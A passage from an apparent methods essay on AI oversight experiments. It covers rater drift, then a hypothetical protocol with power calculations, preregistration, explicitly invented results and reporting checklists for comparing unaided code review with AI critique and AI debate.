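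A single correction for the second reviewer's strictness wouldn't have been enough, because the difference between the reviewers varied by criterion and by batch. The second reviewer was much harsher about delays (by 1.40 standard deviations) and only slightly harsher about the structure of the conversation (0.13), but flagged fewer critical failures (2.0% compared with 5.0%). The gap in overall scores ranged from 0.53 to 0.90 across batches. The first reviewer scored part of every batch, and those scores alone rose by 0.124 standard deviations a month, so the improvement doesn't depend on assuming a constant gap.

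Zhang and Esposito recommend giving part of every batch to two raters and having at least one rater work on every batch. Before reporting any trend, analysts can then estimate how raters differ within each batch, where everyone is judging the same version of the agent. Cases should go to raters at random, or one rater may seem strict only because they got the harder interviews. The same applies to AI judges, and each new version counts as a new rater.

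Overlap can't reveal a change that all the raters share. If both reviewers came to expect more of the agent as it improved, their scores would understate its progress. Arena voters seem to have come to expect more even of models that hadn't changed. Mixing in old recordings would again help to measure this shift, as long as the reviewers don't know which recordings are old. Rescoring old recordings wouldn't correct for changes in the kinds of people being interviewed, which may also occur, as they did in this study.

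## A worked protocol for comparing three oversight methods

A hypothetical company employs several hundred people to review code changes that an AI agent writes. The reviewers currently work unaided, but the company is considering giving them either an AI-written critique of each change or a short debate about it between two AI systems. It wants to know which of the three methods would make a permanent, practised team most accurate.

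The estimand is the difference between methods in average accuracy on the 121st to 160th cases after training, for reviewers with at least a year of unaided experience. *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) quotes an interviewee who complained that researchers often conflate how well people use AI now with how well they would use it after a few years. Fixing the range of cases in advance makes it harder to confuse the two.

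### The three methods and the cases

All reviewers can run the code and search the web. The critique describes possible faults in up to 300 words. The debate follows Carro and colleagues' format, with three rounds of at most 100 words per side. Both sides write each round at the same time and see only the earlier rounds, because a judge may otherwise favour whoever speaks second. Half the reviewers see the "faulty" side's argument first.

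The researchers generate every critique and debate before the study starts, using one version of one model, and store the text with the prompts and settings, so later model updates can't affect the study. However, reviewers can't ask follow-up questions, so the results won't apply to an interactive critic.

The reviewers judge 960 code changes, half of them faulty, for which senior engineers have established the right verdicts. All three groups use the same screen, but the unaided group sees an empty panel where the others see AI text. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) recommends this kind of "placeholder" so that a better interface isn't mistaken for a better AI system.

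### The schedule

| Day | Work | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Baseline block, everyone unaided | 40 |
| 2–3 | Random assignment, then training in one method | As many as needed |
| 4–7 | Test blocks 1 to 4, one a day, with the assigned method | 160 |
| 8 | Last block, everyone unaided | 40 |

Each block has two sessions of 20 cases with a half-hour break between them. Reviewers earn an hourly wage and don't see the right answers after training ends. The last block comes one day after the fourth test block, so it measures how people would cope with an outage rather than what they would remember months later.

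Training ends when a reviewer follows the method's written steps correctly on nine of ten consecutive practice cases. The unaided group trains too, using the company's ordinary checklist. The software records how long everyone takes. Anyone who hasn't met the standard after eight hours moves on to the test blocks and stays in the analysis.

Reviewers have up to ten minutes per case. In the court study by Worledge and colleagues, the software marked any requirement still blank after ten minutes as satisfied, which can make a slow reviewer look lenient. In this protocol, a blank counts as a wrong answer, and the researchers report the number of blanks separately.

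To rotate the cases, the researchers divide them into 24 sets of 40, matched for length, programming language and type of fault. They group the sets into four books of six, one set for each block. Each book has six orders, rotated so that every set appears once in every block, which makes 24 schedules across the four books.

Twelve reviewers share each schedule. After the baseline block, the researchers rank these twelve by score, divide them into four trios of similar ability, and randomly assign one member of each trio to each method. The three groups therefore start almost equal in ability, and each method covers the same cases in the same blocks. All three groups start in the same week.

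### How many reviewers

The earlier formula for separate groups with a baseline test needs one change. There are three comparisons between methods, so each uses a third of the 5% significance level, and 2.39 replaces 1.96. With a standard deviation of 10 points, a baseline correlation of 0.6, a 4-point difference and 80% power, each group needs:

2 × (2.39 + 0.84)² × (10² / 4²) × (1 − 0.6²) ≈ 84 reviewers

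If 15% of participants drop out, the study must recruit 84 / 0.85, or 99 people per group after rounding up. The 297 recruits would spend roughly 5,900 hours on training and reviewing. They form 99 trios, which don't divide evenly among the schedules, so three schedules get one extra trio each.

The 15 extra people per group can make up for dropouts, a lower correlation between blocks, or variation in a method's benefit between cases, but not for all three. On reasonable assumptions, chance variation in scores on 40 cases limits the correlation between two blocks to about 0.63, so the assumed 0.6 is optimistic. If the correlation were 0.5, 99 people in each group would have to finish. The formula also ignores variation in a method's benefit between cases. If that variation had a standard deviation of 15 points, each group would also need 99 people who finish.

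Kelly and colleagues also recommend requiring p < 0.005 for new claims about the effects of AI, because the field is young and early mistakes could set bad precedents. Dividing 0.005 among three comparisons would raise the group size to 128, or 151 allowing for dropouts. The invented company keeps the 5% level because it can reverse its decision later, but agrees to call any result that misses the stricter standard "suggestive", the weakest of the labels Kelly and colleagues propose.

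### The pilot and stopping rules

Thirty other reviewers, ten per method, first complete a pilot consisting of the baseline, the training and two test blocks. The pilot is meant to find confusing instructions, broken software and cases that are too easy or too hard. It can't show which method is better, since the margin of error on a difference between groups of ten would be about 7 points. It also can't estimate the correlation precisely, since if it found 0.6, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.8. The researchers therefore agree that they can use the pilot results to increase the size of the main study but not to reduce it. *CONSORT 2010 statement: extension to randomised pilot and feasibility trials* (Eldridge, Chan and colleagues, 2016) is a reporting guideline for pilots of any design.

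The main study goes ahead only if:

- at least 27 of the 30 finish
- average accuracy in every group is between 60% and 85%
- people with an aid open it on at least 80% of cases.

The last condition matters because people may ignore a debate. Jain and colleagues tested a one-turn debate as one form of assistance. Raters who saw it did about as well as unaided raters, whether the AI fact-checker was right or wrong, and the researchers suggest that these raters may have ignored it.

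The researchers pause the main study if the wrong text appears in more than 1% of cases, if the engineers have to reverse more than 2% of their verdicts, or if any group loses a quarter of its members. Nobody compares the methods' scores until the last reviewer has finished, so nobody can stop the study early because their preferred method is ahead.

### The preregistration

Preregistration means publishing a dated plan before collecting the data. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for AI evaluations, lists several places to do this, including the American Economic Association's trial registry, the Open Science Framework and AsPredicted. The company's plan commits it to the following:

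- The main outcome is accuracy in test block 4.
- The main analysis is a mixed-effects logistic model of every judgment in the test blocks. It has terms for method, block, method by block, baseline score, person and case, and the researchers convert its results into percentage points.
- Everyone counts in the group they were assigned to, even if they ignored the aid. People who leave early contribute the blocks they finished.
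- The smallest lead worth paying for is 3 points.
- Secondary outcomes are the change in each gap between blocks 1 and 4, hits and false alarms, time, workload, dropouts and the last unaided block. Any other analysis is exploratory.

Without the first commitment, the researchers could choose between several winners after seeing the results.

### Invented results

| Block | Unaided | Critique | Debate |
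|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline (all unaided) | 70.1% | 70.0% | 69.9% |
| Test 1 | 73.1% | 77.9% | 72.4% |
| Test 2 | 75.0% | 78.8% | 76.3% |
| Test 3 | 77.0% | 79.2% | 80.1% |
| Test 4 | 78.2% | 79.1% | 82.6% |
| Last (all unaided) | 78.9% | 75.8% | 79.6% |

The critique leads in the first two test blocks and the debate in the last two. These are the preregistered comparisons for block 4, with intervals widened to allow for making three of them:

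| Comparison | Difference | Interval | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate minus unaided | 4.4 points | 1.2 to 7.6 | 0.001 |
| Debate minus critique | 3.5 points | 0.3 to 6.7 | 0.009 |
| Critique minus unaided | 0.9 points | −2.2 to 4.0 | 0.49 |

Debate is the best method by the company's rule, though the evidence that it beats the critique is only suggestive. The critique may still help practised reviewers, since the interval includes benefits of up to 4 points.

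Debate gained 9 points on the critique between the first and fourth test blocks (95% interval 6.3 to 11.7), so the gain is very unlikely to be due to chance. The critique would have come out ahead in a one-day study, because it led debate by 5.5 points in the first block. It also comes out ahead when the four blocks are averaged, 78.8% to 77.9%.

The critique group's lead over unaided reviewers shrank mainly because the unaided reviewers improved by 5.1 points while the critique group improved by 1.2. The critique group may have stopped checking carefully, or it may have had less left to learn. Distinguishing these explanations would have required some reviewers to start using the critique late.

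Accuracy also hides a difference in the kinds of mistakes people made. In block 4, unaided reviewers flagged 74% of faulty changes and 17.6% of sound ones. The figures were 84% and 25.8% with the critique, and 82% and 16.8% with debate. Much of the critique's effect was therefore a threshold shift. Suppose the company reviews 1,000 changes, of which 100 are faulty, and reviewers behave as they did in the study:

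| | Missed faults | False alarms | Review time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided | 26 | 158 | 67 hours |
| Critique | 16 | 232 | 72 hours |
| Debate | 18 | 151 | 85 hours |

If each false alarm takes a developer half an hour, every additional fault caught takes about four hours of developer time with the critique and two with debate. These numbers are rough because reviewers would probably flag fewer changes if only a tenth were faulty. Debate training also took longer (4 hours, compared with 2 for the critique and 1.5 for unaided review), but that is a small amount of time for a permanent team, which needs the training only once.

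The main reason to doubt debate's lead is that 20 people dropped out of that group, compared with 13 from the critique group and 12 from the unaided group. If the eight additional dropouts relative to the unaided group would have scored 15 points below the rest of the debate group, debate's average would fall to 81.2% and its lead over critique to 2.1 points, which is less than the company considers worth paying for. The researchers should check those people's earlier scores and their reasons for leaving before recommending debate.

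In the last block, the critique group scored 3.1 points below the group that had never had an aid (95% interval 0.5 to 5.7). It was still almost 6 points above its own baseline, so the gap looks more like missed practice than lost skill. The debate group scored about as well as the unaided group but 3 points lower than it had the day before, so it still needed the debates to do its best work.

Without this block, the company might have taken the critique group's 79.1% as a measure of what its reviewers could do alone. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found this kind of overestimate in a study of logic puzzles, where participants' results with AI help available overstated how well they later did without it. Working alone afterwards, those who had asked for help solved 3.42 puzzles a minute, while the others solved 3.86. Participants chose whether to ask for help,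 so this difference may be due to weaker solvers asking more often.

Based on these results, the company should try debate with its permanent team, provided the dropouts don't explain its lead. A firm hiring people for a single day should prefer the critique, unless false alarms are very expensive. Debate scores were still rising in the fourth block, so the study doesn't show where they would level off. It also doesn't show whether reviewers would still read the debates carefully after a thousand cases.

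### A version for 24 reviewers

Few companies can recruit 297 reviewers. With 24 reviewers split into three groups of eight, a study could reliably detect only differences of about 14 points or more. A crossover design can detect much smaller differences with the same 24 people. Each reviewer trains in all three methods, then reviews two blocks of 40 cases with each. The researchers assign four reviewers to each of the six possible orders of the methods and give each reviewer one of the 24 case schedules. They match schedules to orders so that reviewers use each method on every set of cases about equally often.

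If the earlier assumptions hold and carryover is negligible, this design can detect differences of about 5 points. In return, the company has to give up several claims:

- It can't say which method is best after long practice. Over the first 80 cases in the large study, the critique was 4 points ahead of debate, so a crossover could easily recommend the wrong method for a permanent team.
- It can't say what using an aid does to unaided skill, because every reviewer uses both aids.
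- It can't rule out unequal carryover from the critiques or the debates.
- It can't treat a difference that isn't significant as proof that two methods are equally good.
- It can't say which reviewers or cases benefit most. Kelly and colleagues estimate that testing such differences takes about four times as many people as testing an average effect.

*Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) found a statistically significant benefit from an AI agent's help with only five participants, who tried to reproduce the results of 20 papers with and without it. The sample was too small to examine closely whether the benefit differed between fields. All five participants were also co-authors, so their expectations could have affected the results. A small team should at least exclude the people who built the aid from participating.

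If the company cares most about practised reviewers, it should drop one method instead of using a crossover. It could assign 12 people to each of the remaining two for several months, with 160 cases before they start and another 160 at the end. This design could detect a difference of about 6 points if people's underlying ability stays as stable as assumed earlier. I would choose it for a permanent team because it answers the original question for two methods, while the crossover answers a different question for all three.

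### What to report

Kelly and colleagues give 33 guidelines for randomised trials of how AI affects people. They acknowledge that nobody has yet tested whether following the guidelines improves research, and that small teams may lack the resources to do so. Dwan and colleagues adapted the CONSORT checklist, which medical journals use, for crossover trials. They worked from the 2010 version, which *CONSORT 2025 statement* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025) has since replaced with a list of 30 items. A crossover report should now combine the new list with Dwan and colleagues' additions.

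Some evidence suggests that such checklists help. Hopewell and colleagues cite a review of evaluations covering 16,604 trials, in which reports in journals that endorsed CONSORT were more complete on 25 of 27 items, but better journals may also be more likely to endorse CONSORT.

These are the items that matter most in an oversight study:

| Topic | What to report |
|---|---|
| Plan | Where and when the researchers registered it, and every departure from it |
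| Outcome | The one main outcome, and the smallest difference that would matter in practice |
| People | Their skill and experience with AI before assignment, and how many joined, finished and entered the analysis in each group |
| Assignment | How chance decided it, and who could have known the next assignment |
| AI system | Version, settings, prompts, interface and any change during the study |
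| Actual use | How often people used the aid, and whether the unaided group secretly used AI |
| Results | Differences in original units, with intervals and exact p-values |
| Harms | Over-reliance and loss of skill, measured the same way in every group |
| Crossovers: design | Why the design suits the question, the length of periods and gaps, and why carryover should be negligible |
| Crossovers: size | A calculation that uses the variation within people |
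| Crossovers: results | Dropouts for each sequence and period, scores for each method in each period, and the correlation between a person's scores |

Kelly and colleagues mention learning only as one of many things to check, so oversight researchers should also report training time for each method and scores by block, even when each person uses only one method. Readers can then work out whether the result applies to newcomers, practised people or neither.

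### Signs that a paper mishandled practice

Incomplete reporting is common even in medicine. Dwan and colleagues cite a review in which only 23 of 75 crossover trials of pain treatments described a sample size calculation that used variation within people. A reader of an oversight study should look for these problems:

- Everyone used the methods in the same order, or the paper doesn't give the order.
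- The researchers balanced the order but report only one average per method.
- They treat a non-significant order effect as proof that there was no carryover.
- The unaided scores come from an earlier round or from people with a different amount of practice.
- The new method's users had more training or feedback than the others, or the paper doesn't say how much anyone had.
- The paper draws conclusions about professional use from a single session with newcomers.
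- It reports that people improved over time, but the later scores come only from those who stayed.
- It claims that an aid taught people something, or made them worse, without a group that never had the aid.

None of these problems is enough to dismiss a paper. The reader should work out which method the problem favours and whether the bias could be as large as the reported difference. A fixed order matters much less when the gap is 18 points, as Bowman and colleagues found, than when the method tested second leads by 3 points.
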